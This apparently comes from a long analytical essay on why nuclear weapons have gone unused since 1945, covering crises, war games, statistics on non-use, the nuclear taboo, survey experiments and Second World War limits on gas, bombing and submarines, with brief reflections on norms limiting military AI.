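A year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but ordered its air force not to cross the line. American officials later said they had seen signs that Pakistan was preparing nuclear missiles, which Pakistani officials denied. Under heavy American pressure, Pakistan's prime minister agreed in July to withdraw. India's restraint fits Schelling's theory well, because India kept to an existing boundary that Pakistan could easily recognise. It is weaker evidence about the nuclear line, since India was winning without nuclear weapons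 and had a policy of not using them first.

By May 2025 the two air forces no longer avoided firing across the boundary. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets well inside Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missiles and drones for four days before a ceasefire. Bunn describes this as the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The nuclear limit held, but both governments had used up much of their room to escalate without crossing it. Counting only nuclear explosions would miss this difference from 1999.

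Bunn reports that in the autumn of 2022, American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson that November but did not reach Crimea, so the estimate's condition was never met. The United States warned Russia of severe consequences, and China publicly opposed nuclear threats. Outsiders do not know whether these warnings stopped Putin or whether he did not intend to use the weapons.

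Costlow began his study, *Restraints at the Nuclear Brink* (2023), because officials and reporters kept listing reasons why Russia might escalate and leaving out reasons why it might not. His complaint suggests that an audience that hears only about the pressures towards nuclear use will find any high estimate easy to believe, though it does not show that the 50% was too high.

In 2026 the United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, were at war with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. By 1 September, the 186th day of the war according to Nicastro's *Iran War Day 186* (2026), President Trump had ruled out a nuclear attack. He had replied "What a stupid question" when asked about one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran*. He was still ruling it out in mid-October, when International Business Times' *Trump is Reportedly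 Considering Resuming Attacks Against Iran* (2026) quoted him as saying, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." In November, Altman (2026) called the idea absurd in *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?* but still thought it needed discussing.

Trump said that Iran was already defeated and that he did not need nuclear weapons. He did not say that using them would be wrong or would set a dangerous precedent. His answers are reassuring about Iran, but less so about whether he would respect the nuclear limit in a war he was losing.

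| Crisis | Who proposed or feared nuclear use | What stopped it | Did the line make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Truman said it was under consideration | Few bombs, fears for Europe, allied objections | Partly |
| Korea, 1953 | Eisenhower raised it, with Dulles in support | Concern about allies, then the armistice | Some, but Eisenhower never had to choose |
| Taiwan Strait, 1954–55 | Most of the Joint Chiefs | China offered talks | Untested |
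| Taiwan Strait, 1958 | American commanders | Eisenhower, and conventional defence | Probably, alongside fear of Soviet retaliation |
| Cuba, 1962 | Both leaders feared it; B-59's captain may have prepared for it | A negotiated deal; a calmer officer on B-59 | Little on the submarine |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | Westmoreland and Nixon considered it | Their colleagues and superiors, few good targets | Probably |
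| Middle East, 1973 | Dayan, on one account | Meir's refusal | Perhaps |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | Petrov's instruments reported an attack | Petrov doubted the warning | No |
| Kargil, 1999 | American officials feared it | India's restraint, American pressure | Unclear |
| Ukraine, 2022 | American agencies feared it | Ukraine did not reach Crimea; foreign warnings | Unknown |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Outside governments feared it | A ceasefire after four days | Unclear |
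| Iran, 2026 | Commentators discussed it | Trump said he had no need of it | No sign of it |

### What might follow a first use

No nuclear-armed government has used a nuclear weapon against another, so there is no historical record of what would happen afterward. Strategists have to rely on war games, which are a poor substitute. The best known is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June and July 1983. Frank Jones of the US Army War College describes it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*.

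Schelling, who had failed to win Pentagon approval for a similar game in the Kennedy years, suggested this one and led the umpires. Several hundred people took part over twelve days spread across seven weeks. The American side followed NATO doctrine and a modified version of the real plan for nuclear war. Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, made the final decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, and that the news might leak to Moscow.

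The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. Soviet and allied armies then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered strikes with a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet players replied in kind, aiming to stop NATO's reinforcements.

The front then stabilised. This was the likeliest moment for limited nuclear use to bring a pause, but both sides moved up to longer-range weapons and wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Next they attacked military targets with strategic weapons and hit cities as well. Finally Weinberger ordered NATO's last stage, a general nuclear attack, and the dead numbered half a billion.

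NATO's strategists had assumed that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire after a few limited nuclear strikes. In the game, the players on the Soviet side did not. According to the official report, signals that one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". Paul Nitze had feared something very close to this in 1961, when Schelling proposed sending messages with nuclear weapons. The result also counts against Brodie's suggestion that small nuclear weapons might check escalation, though a single game can't refute it.

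The broad outline of the story is probably sound, because the public accounts agree on it, but the details are less certain. The Pentagon blacked out so much of the official report before releasing it that the findings are missing. Public accounts depend mainly on three sources: Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game and later wrote a book; a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger; and a New York Times article by William Langewiesche. Karber was recalling events from almost forty years earlier. Jones's account is also inconsistent. It has the strikes hitting a naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both in the European Soviet Union, but then says that the European Soviet Union remained untouched.

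Even a perfect record of the game would be limited evidence. Americans played the Soviet leaders, so the game tested how American experts expected Moscow to behave. The players were also told to follow existing doctrine, which led to escalation in stages. NATO's Able Archer exercise later that year followed a similar course. *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013) made public an exercise document which records that "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression". Blue was NATO and Orange its opponent. But the planners had scripted this outcome beforehand, so it shows only what they considered plausible.

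Repeated games have had more mixed results. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *nuclear war games* (2024) describes a simulated war between the United States and China that its designers ran 15 times. Three runs ended in general nuclear war. That proportion is not an estimate of the real danger, because the designers wanted to find out what makes nuclear use more likely and left out ethics and wider politics. But the runs do show that players don't always reach the same outcome as in Proud Prophet. Diplomacy affected the results much more than nuclear brinkmanship did.

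Costlow makes the fullest case that a nuclear war could stay limited. He argues that if fear of annihilation holds leaders back before the first nuclear explosion, there is no logical reason for it to stop doing so afterwards, and the fear might well grow. A terrified leader may strike harder, but he may also look for a way out. Costlow sets three conditions: both sides must believe that the war can stay limited, both must prefer a limited war to a general one, and at least one of them must be able to show this convincingly. In Proud Prophet, the leaders on both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear war and had a hotline, but they failed to meet the third condition. That condition is also the hardest to prepare for, because a government that has just used a nuclear weapon must convince its enemy of its moderation.

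### What zero uses can prove

By 2026, 81 years had passed without nuclear use in war, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that the yearly risk is tiny.

Suppose that each year carries the same chance, p, of nuclear use, independently of other years. The chance of 81 years without use is then (1 − p)^81. By a common convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the actual record less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^81 equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3.6%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3 divided by n for an event that has not happened in n trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here 3 divided by 81 is about 3.7%.

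The true risk could be far below this ceiling, but the record does little to show how far. The world had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without nuclear use if the yearly risk was 1%, and a 92% chance if it was 0.1%. A yearly risk ten times smaller therefore makes the record only about twice as likely.

Over the next 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to a 5% chance of nuclear use, a risk of 1% to nearly 40%, and a risk of 3.7% to about 85%. Bunn tells his students that a yearly chance of one in a thousand sounds negligible but comes to almost 10% over a century.

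One could count crises instead of years, since most of the danger probably comes in crises. If the twelve cases in the table were equally dangerous and independent, twelve escapes would be compatible with a risk of up to 22% in each. The cases were not equally dangerous, and someone else would draw up a different list. Still, the exercise shows why the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis does not prove Kennedy's estimate wrong, since a one-in-three danger passes harmlessly two times out of three.

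#### Survivorship bias

The calculation also assumes that somebody would be around to do it whatever had happened, which is doubtful for the worst outcomes. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would now be examining the record. People who look back on their history will always find no war that wiped them out, whether such a war was very unlikely or they were very lucky.

How much this weakens the inference depends on how often a first use would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. People would have survived a single bomb on Kaesong in 1953 and recorded it, so the absence of such a record is real evidence about the risk. But if half of all first uses would have led to a war with no survivors, survivors could expect to see only the other half, and the ceiling on the yearly risk would double to about 7.4%. If every first use would have ended that way, the clean record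 would be no evidence about the risk. One half is certainly too high, since even a very large nuclear war would probably leave some people alive. Philosophers disagree about whether to make this correction at all, but it can only raise the ceiling.

A more ordinary kind of selection affects the list of near misses. Historians know about B-59 because its crew lived and some of them talked. Governments may still be hiding other incidents, which would make the past look safer than it was. But writers like to retell dramatic incidents such as Able Archer, which can make them seem more dangerous than they were.

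#### Changing conditions

The assumption of a constant risk is the weakest part of the calculation. In 1950 two countries had nuclear weapons, and one of them had only just tested its first. Nine countries have them now. The restraint of an American president who had few bombs and faced no threat to his own cities is weak evidence of how a Pakistani general would act under attack from a larger neighbour, or a Russian president who feared losing Crimea. If only the years since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 are comparable, the record is 28 years long, and by the rule of three the yearly risk could be as high as about 11%.

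Conditions have also changed recently. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces lapsed on 5 February 2026. *全球核风险多点升温* (2026), a survey of nuclear dangers in the Chinese magazine 环球杂志, reports a warning by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades. In June, SIPRI counted 12,187 warheads worldwide, slightly fewer than a year before. Its director nevertheless told AFP, in *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*, that the dangers were rising, partly because governments were taking weapons out of storage and putting them on missiles and aircraft. These changes don't provide a new yearly figure, but they do mean that most of the 81 years without nuclear use in war passed under different arsenals, treaties and leaders.

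## What kept nuclear weapons unused: norm, fear or luck

Some causes of nuclear restraint would be easier to copy for AI than others. If governments have held back because they think nuclear use is wrong, campaigners and diplomats could try to build a similar belief about some uses of AI. If governments have held back because a nuclear war could destroy their own cities, there is much less to copy, since hardly any use of AI would have that consequence. If the weapons have gone unused only through luck, the nuclear record contains no method to copy.

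### The case for a taboo

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) made the best-known argument that a norm helped keep nuclear weapons unused. She started from cases that fear of retaliation does not explain. For roughly the first ten years of the nuclear age, the United States had either a monopoly or an overwhelming lead, yet it used no nuclear weapon after Nagasaki. Nuclear powers also fought opponents that had no nuclear weapons without using their own: Britain against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982, the United States against Iraq in 1991, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where it accepted defeat.

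Weaker countries have also behaved as if they did not expect a nuclear attack. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel. Tannenwald suggests that the general revulsion against nuclear weapons may have reassured them. This is plausible, though Argentina's leaders could also have reasoned that a nuclear weapon would be of little use to Britain in a fight over islands where British subjects lived.

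Tannenwald keeps the taboo separate from the record of non-use, because it would be circular to cite 81 years of non-use as evidence for the taboo that is supposed to explain them. She looked for the taboo in what American officials said and weighed when they considered using the bomb. Her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, covers the same four cases as her article of the same name: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War.

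Nina Tannenwald thinks the taboo restrains leaders who would otherwise use the bomb, but also puts nuclear weapons in a category of their own and makes restraint part of what it means to be a civilised country. A side effect is that people look less critically at other weapons. In Vietnam, for example, the United States dropped conventional bombs equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

Tannenwald claims only that an explanation of non-use is incomplete without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of the record. She writes that norms "do not determine outcomes, they shape realms of possibility". She also concedes that "taboo" is too strong a word for the early years. Eisenhower and Dulles agreed in 1953 that the taboo would have to go, which suggests they saw it as an obstacle and did not consider using nuclear weapons unthinkable.

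According to Tannenwald, the American government consistently resisted the norm against using nuclear weapons, and peace movements in many countries did much to establish it. Countries without nuclear weapons had the most to gain from the norm, because they could not retaliate in kind against a nuclear attack.

### Fear, usefulness and precedent

Deterrence, the obvious rival explanation, explains well why the two superpowers held back from the late 1950s, once Soviet forces could destroy American cities. Tannenwald accepts this but disputes that fear of retaliation explains all restraint, including restraint towards countries that could not retaliate.

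A broader version of the argument adds practical obstacles, such as the shortage of bombs in Korea and of good targets in Vietnam, and worries about long-term consequences. Such obstacles can restrain a government that has no moral objection to using nuclear weapons. Accurate conventional weapons now do many jobs that once seemed to need a nuclear explosion.

Allies' objections are harder to classify. In 1950 American officials had to consider that they might lose British support if they used the bomb in Korea. Someone who thinks only interests matter would treat that as an ordinary strategic drawback. Tannenwald would ask why British support was at risk, and much of the answer is that people in Britain thought the bomb was different from other weapons. A norm can therefore restrain a leader who does not share it, if people whose help he needs do.

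A leader with no moral objection to using nuclear weapons may also hold back to avoid setting a precedent. A president might see nothing wrong with destroying a remote bunker with a small nuclear weapon and still refuse, because Russia or China might cite the example later. This motive is only as strong as the chance that others will notice and copy, whereas a leader with a moral objection would refuse even if nobody could find out.

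None of these motives has been tested in the hardest case, where a nuclear-armed government must either use its weapons or let an invader destroy its country. The law on this case is also unsettled. In 1996 the World Court advised that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake.

Luck matters most when the outcome doesn't depend on leaders' motives, as with the submarine B-59 or the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Tannenwald also thinks that luck played a part. But luck is a poor explanation for the years of American restraint in Vietnam. The most likely explanation is a mixture of causes that changed over time. In the early 1950s, the scarcity of weapons and the objections of allies mattered more than the taboo. Later, fear kept the superpowers from attacking each other, while the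 norm probably mattered more in wars against countries without the bomb. Throughout the period, luck kept accidents from leading to nuclear use.

### What the public would accept

If the taboo is a widely shared belief, ordinary people should reject nuclear weapons even when the weapons would be useful. Researchers have tested this by giving people a fictional crisis and varying one detail at a time.

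Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Only about a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, but about half did when the conventional strike was half as likely to work. The researchers concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and decided mainly by military usefulness.

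For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tried to recreate President Truman's choice of 1945 in a July 2015 survey of a representative sample of Americans. In the scenario, as Stanford News (2017) describes it, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran, in which case 20,000 Americans would die, or use a nuclear weapon that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. Sagan said in a talk that 60% supported using the bomb, and that almost 60% still approved when the number of Iranian dead was two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use (quoted in Stanford FSI, *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*).

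Approving of a strike is a weaker commitment than choosing it, since people may support a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. Responses may also have reflected attitudes to Muslims as well as to nuclear weapons. Both experiments put the target in a mainly Muslim country, and Tannenwald titled her 2021 reply "Public Support for Using Nuclear Weapons on Muslims". The targets, Iran and al-Qaeda, also could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

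Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) got a different answer in *Too brutal for war*, which used a different enemy. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about a war in which China and Russia were fighting Japan. Each person compared ten pairs of possible strikes on a munitions factory. The strikes varied at random in weapon (cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear), chance of success (95% or 65%) and number of people killed ("some", "many" or "a massive amount"), so the researchers could separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects.

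Nuclear weapons came last. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. This is good evidence that the nuclear label itself matters, but some respondents may have chosen out of fear, since China and Russia can retaliate. The difference between nuclear and chemical or biological weapons was also small, so the public seems to draw its main line around weapons of mass destruction in general, a wider category than strategists mean by the firebreak.

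*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and Post, 2026) reports the newest version of the Iran experiment, a survey of 2,957 American adults in the autumn of 2024. Support for a nuclear strike depended heavily on how many American soldiers would die if the ground war went on, which the survey varied. With no troop deaths mentioned, 13.8% preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, compared with 50% when 40,000 troops would die. For a strike that would kill two million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Overall, about 70% chose to continue the ground war, so these respondents were less willing to use the bomb than the 2017 figures might suggest. The sample came from an online panel with roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and was not fully representative.

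Slovic and Post then asked everyone to choose again, this time among the ground war and both nuclear strikes. Among people who had first seen only the two-million strike, support for some kind of nuclear attack rose from 27.6% to 40%. The smaller strike now looked like a compromise, and one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had started with the smaller strike, support barely changed when the larger one was added, going from 31.6% to 32.2%. The result supports Schelling's suspicion of small nuclear weapons, because an adviser who presents a limited strike alongside a much larger one may make the limited one easier to order.

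Ordinary opinion polls usually find much more opposition to nuclear weapons than experiments do. *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025), which draws on an Italian survey, argues that polls collect considered opinions in the abstract, while experiments produce emotional reactions to a crisis. Both could be accurate, in which case the taboo is real but gives way under the pressure of a crisis, when it is needed.

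The taboo also depends on outsiders condemning whoever breaks it. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind their own government's nuclear use but that foreigners, even allies, would be more doubtful. Schwartz (2024) tested this in the United States and India. In a summary for Lawfare, Schwartz reports that people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country about as much as by their own, with support between 37% and 54%. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. A government that used a nuclear weapon against a weak and unpopular enemy could therefore expect some sympathy from its allies and partners, and less punishment than a taboo implies.

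One self-interested argument against using nuclear weapons does seem to last. Sagan and Valentino later showed people arguments for and against nuclear use, and most lost their effect once people heard the other side. The exception, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, was the warning that American use might encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Support for nuclear use stayed lower even after people heard the counterarguments.

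### From the public to leaders

Members of the public do not order nuclear strikes, and they answer these surveys without having to live with the consequences. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports matching experiments on the public and on American military officers and strategists. The professionals were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject were also more reluctant, which suggests that the high figures in other surveys partly reflect answers from people who had hardly thought about it.

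Leaders do pay some attention to the public, though. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Herzog and colleagues (2025) told some British members of parliament and British and American officials that the public favoured a nuclear strike, and told others that it didn't. In a scenario where Iran had used chemical weapons, those who heard that the public was in favour were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first. In a scenario where North Korea had carried out a nuclear attack, the effect appeared among British officials but not among American officials or British parliamentarians, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

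The surveys therefore show that an American president who wanted to use a nuclear weapon against a weak enemy would probably find many supporters, and that public disgust can't be relied on to stop him. They don't show that a president would want to use one. The beliefs of the few people who would make the decision matter more, and researchers can usually study those only years later, in archives.

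### Watts's forecast, thirteen years on

Watts wrote his 2013 study largely to warn that the limit on nuclear use was weakening. He thought Americans and Europeans were mistaking their hopes for reality. He argued that the firebreak was narrowing and the taboo weakening in Russia, Pakistan, India, Iran and possibly China. His clearest example was Russian doctrine, which envisaged using a few very small nuclear weapons to "de-escalate" a conventional war, while the United States was trying to rely less on nuclear weapons. Watts concluded that nuclear use within ten or twenty years seemed increasingly possible.

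More than half of the longer period has passed without nuclear use, which counts only slightly against his prediction. If he meant a 50% chance of use over twenty years, spread evenly, there was still a 64% chance of getting through the first thirteen years without it. If the true twenty-year risk were only 10%, that chance would have been 93%. The record so far therefore favours the lower figure by about three to two, which is too little to settle the matter.

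Changes in doctrine give him more support. Russia's 2014 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the very existence of the state. The November 2024 version requires only a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and it covers Belarus as well. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear country's support as a joint attack, a clause plainly aimed at Ukraine and its Western backers. A 2022 North Korean law permits nuclear use before an enemy has struck and calls for an automatic nuclear attack if the country's command system is in danger. Pakistan has developed Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for use against an invading army, and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

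Other evidence is mixed. China had about 250 warheads when Watts wrote and at least 600 by 2025, but it has kept its promise not to use them first. India has kept a similar promise, which has some exceptions, although its defence minister said in 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. Iran still has no nuclear weapons. In August 2025, three months after its fighting with India, Pakistan announced a new force for conventional missiles. This could widen the firebreak by giving Pakistani leaders more options before turning to nuclear weapons, provided India can tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones. The United States put a low-yield warhead on some of its submarine missiles around the end of 2019, which moved its position closer to the one Watts criticised in Russia.

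A nuclear doctrine is also partly a threat, and governments have reasons to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Russian leaders have made many nuclear threats since 2022 and carried out none. These threats work only because everyone believes that a nuclear explosion would be momentous, so Russia has been relying on the special status of nuclear weapons even while straining that status. The threats have not visibly changed Russian opinion. A survey experiment by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, summarised by Peace Research Center Prague, found that Russian support for nuclear use against NATO countries remained stable after the invasion of Ukraine. In the United States, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at UMass Amherst, thinks the new threats may be strengthening the public's desire for nuclear norms.

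Watts makes this harder to judge by treating a wide firebreak and a strong taboo as the same thing. He calls a firebreak wide when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but that reluctance could come from fear rather than a taboo. He was right that several governments were giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their plans, though it is much less clear whether their leaders feel less inhibited about using them.

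### Conventional strikes on a nuclear power's homeland

Schelling expected Soviet leaders to hit back hard if Western troops crossed their border. Several recent attacks on the territory of nuclear-armed states have brought no nuclear reply. Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones, launched from trucks inside Russia, damaged bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. Iran fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and 2025, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan in May 2025.

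This could mean the nuclear line is stronger than Schelling's example suggests. Leaders under attack at home kept treating the type of weapon as the important distinction, even when their doctrine gave them an excuse not to. A conventional explosion is still easy to tell from a nuclear one, so the line remains discrete.

The raid blurred the line between conventional and nuclear war because the bombers it targeted are used for both. Russia had used them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them. They also belong to Russia's nuclear force, and since 2020 Russian doctrine has listed attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as grounds for nuclear use. Ukraine could reasonably regard the raid as conventional warfare while a Russian officer regarded it as the start of something much worse, which is how inadvertent escalation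 begins.

Learning from strikes that go unanswered is also dangerous, because each one makes the next seem safe without showing where the threshold lies. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and its attacks destroyed only part of one arm of Russia's forces. Russia might respond differently to the same raid by NATO, because its leaders would have to consider whether a nuclear strike was about to follow. And once countries stop treating borders and home territory as limits, fewer limits remain between a conventional war and a nuclear one.

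### A limit without Hiroshima or retaliation

A limit on AI would begin without an event like Hiroshima to make the danger vivid. This is a handicap, but Hiroshima did not produce the nuclear taboo by itself. Eight years later, the American president and secretary of state still hoped to get rid of the taboo. Movements, treaties and pressure from countries without the bomb built up the norm over decades, and people could use the same methods for AI without waiting for a disaster. They would need a category that the public recognises as quickly as "nuclear". "AI" is too broad, because it covers translation software as well as weapons. A narrower category could make whatever it leaves out seem acceptable, a side effect Tannenwald describes.

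Fear would be harder to replace. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of unlimited war was enough to deter a government that stood to gain 20 units from crossing a line. If the worst penalty for breaking an AI limit were a 50-unit loss from sanctions, the chance of suffering it would have to reach 40% to deter the same government. Detection and punishment would have to be much more reliable than they ever were for the nuclear limit.

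Generals could usually do without nuclear weapons because they had few good uses for them. This explanation is even less help with AI, which armies want for everyday work. A limit on AI would have a better chance if it covered something that armies could give up with little loss, or that each of them feared more in enemy hands than it valued in its own. In the second case the precedent argument would apply. It doesn't require a founding catastrophe or a threat of annihilation, but other governments must be able to see what was done.

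Relying on luck would fail sooner with AI, because AI systems can act far more often than governments have nuclear crises. If each crisis or incident had a 0.1% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1.2% over a dozen nuclear crises and about 63% over a thousand AI incidents.

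## Limits on gas, bombing of cities, submarines and cyber attacks

The nuclear limit has held since 1945, so it is a poorer guide to how limits fail than the Second World War. Britain and Germany entered the war having promised to restrain three kinds of attack that most people thought barbaric: sinking merchant ships by submarine without warning, bombing civilians, and using poison gas. The promise about submarines lasted about a month, and the one about bombing lasted until 1940. Neither country used gas on the other's troops or cities, although Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

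The three limits make a fair comparison because the same two governments were fighting the same war. Legro (1994) points out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that a difference in what was at stake can't explain why one limit held and two broke. Both sides also thought all three kinds of attack were militarily valuable.

### Submarines

In 1930, governments wrote into international law that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed this rule in the London Protocol of 1936. In practice, the captain had to surface and stop the ship, which exposed the submarine to aircraft and warships.

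Hitler wanted his U-boat captains to obey the limits on submarine attacks, at least at first. Unrestricted attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War, and he hoped to avoid fighting either Britain or America. The U-boats sailed with strict orders, which their commander, Karl Dönitz, repeated by radio on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening the captain of U-30 torpedoed the British liner Athenia off Ireland, killing 112 people. He said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. Legro disputes that the liner was zigzagging or unlit, and adds that the evening was clear and the captain was close enough to see that it had no guns.

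Hitler and the head of his navy did not believe at first that a German submarine had done it. The British assumed that the attack was deliberate and took countermeasures, some of which broke the spirit of the protocol. German submarine officers cited these countermeasures when they asked to be freed from restrictions. On 22 September a German naval staff paper suggested giving "silent approval" to attacks on darkened ships, provided that captains recorded that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that this never became an order. By October, though, Germany was attacking British shipping largely without restriction, and Britain did the same to German shipping from the spring of 1940.

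The rule left much room for dispute. A captain at a periscope had to judge whether a ship was armed or carrying troops, and people in London could not tell his honest mistakes from deliberate attacks.

### The bombing of cities

No treaty protected cities from bombing. Britain and Germany had only an understanding, reached at the start of the war, that they would not bomb civilians or undefended towns. But factories and railway yards were in towns, so bombs that missed them could hit civilians.

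The first bombing incidents confused even those responsible. On 10 May 1940 German bombers lost their way and hit Freiburg, in their own country, killing 57 people, and German propaganda blamed the Allies. The next night British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. On 15 May, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British Cabinet approved a bombing offensive against Germany.

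Until then Bomber Command had attacked only purely military objectives. The Cabinet now let it attack targets "as closely related as possible" to them. In *The Road to Total War*, a RAND Corporation study, Sallagar (1969) called the earlier limit the "last identifiable firebreak" on the British side. Sallagar thought ministers believed they could stop the escalation whenever they chose. But once they had allowed targets that were merely related to military objectives, there was no obvious place to stop short of bombing whole towns.

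The difficulty of flying at night also did much to shift British bombing from factories to towns, because towns were easier to find. In August 1941 a British review of bombing photographs found that among crews who thought they had hit their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. According to Sallagar, when the Cabinet formally made German civilian morale the main aim of the bombing in 1942, it was approving what Bomber Command already did.

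The accidental bombing of London on 24 August 1940 came three months after the Cabinet's decision, so it can't have started the collapse. Twelve German bombers overshot aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of the city. They did light damage and killed four people. Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, and sent the crews to the infantry as punishment.

Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake when he sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin in reply, since twelve aircraft were far too few for a deliberate attack on a capital. He had already asked about bombing Berlin in July and given 1 September as a planning date. Some writers also say that intercepted messages had told him of Hitler's ban, but that claim deserves little weight because it rests on an uncorroborated interview by David Irving, whom a British judge later found to have falsified history.

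On 7 September Germany began its mass raids on London. Sallagar thinks the Berlin raids gave Hitler little more than an excuse for them. Hitler had been threatening an invasion that he did not dare to launch, and each postponement embarrassed him further. Destroying London would distract the world from the invasion and might even force Britain to surrender. So the accident probably affected when city bombing began more than whether it happened, because both leaders already had reasons to want it.

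Sallagar also blames the British habit of expecting retaliation to stay in proportion. British leaders replied to a small raid with a moderately larger one and expected the same of the Nazis, who instead treated any British raid as permission for a far bigger one.

### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas, and Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to observe it when the Second World War began. Both still expected a gas war and prepared for one, and many incidents could have started it.

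In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, which killed or injured several German soldiers. The German army assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. General Franz Halder stopped the German foreign ministry from using the incident for propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the German high command conceded only that the enemy had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and it took no action.

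The worst accident happened in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the harbour and over the town. About a thousand civilians died, along with soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies, who had brought the gas in case they needed to retaliate, covered up the accident. When the secret began to leak, they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first.

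At Anzio a German shell set off chemical munitions in an Allied depot, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that it was an accident. Believing him was a serious risk, because a surprise gas attack would have begun in much the same way.

In one of Legro's less admirable examples, British commanders ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, partly because they feared a gas war in India. Britain and Germany kept to their limit on gas partly because officials on both sides were willing to overlook gas attacks on other people.

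### Culture, fear or a clear line

Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, explains these outcomes by military culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs and customs about how to fight. Officers tend to treat an enemy accident as deliberate and press for retaliation when the forbidden weapon suits their service's way of fighting, and to accept that it was unintended when they dislike the weapon.

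German submariners had trained for aggressive attacks on trade. The Royal Navy preferred battleships and thought of submarines mainly as a weapon against warships. Each navy's first submarine accident of the war fitted its training. The Germans sank a liner, and a week later the British submarine Triton sank another British submarine. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen within easy range. Salmon's captain surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the law required for a liner, but a German aircraft chased him off. He could have torpedoed the Bremen legally because it was carrying troops.

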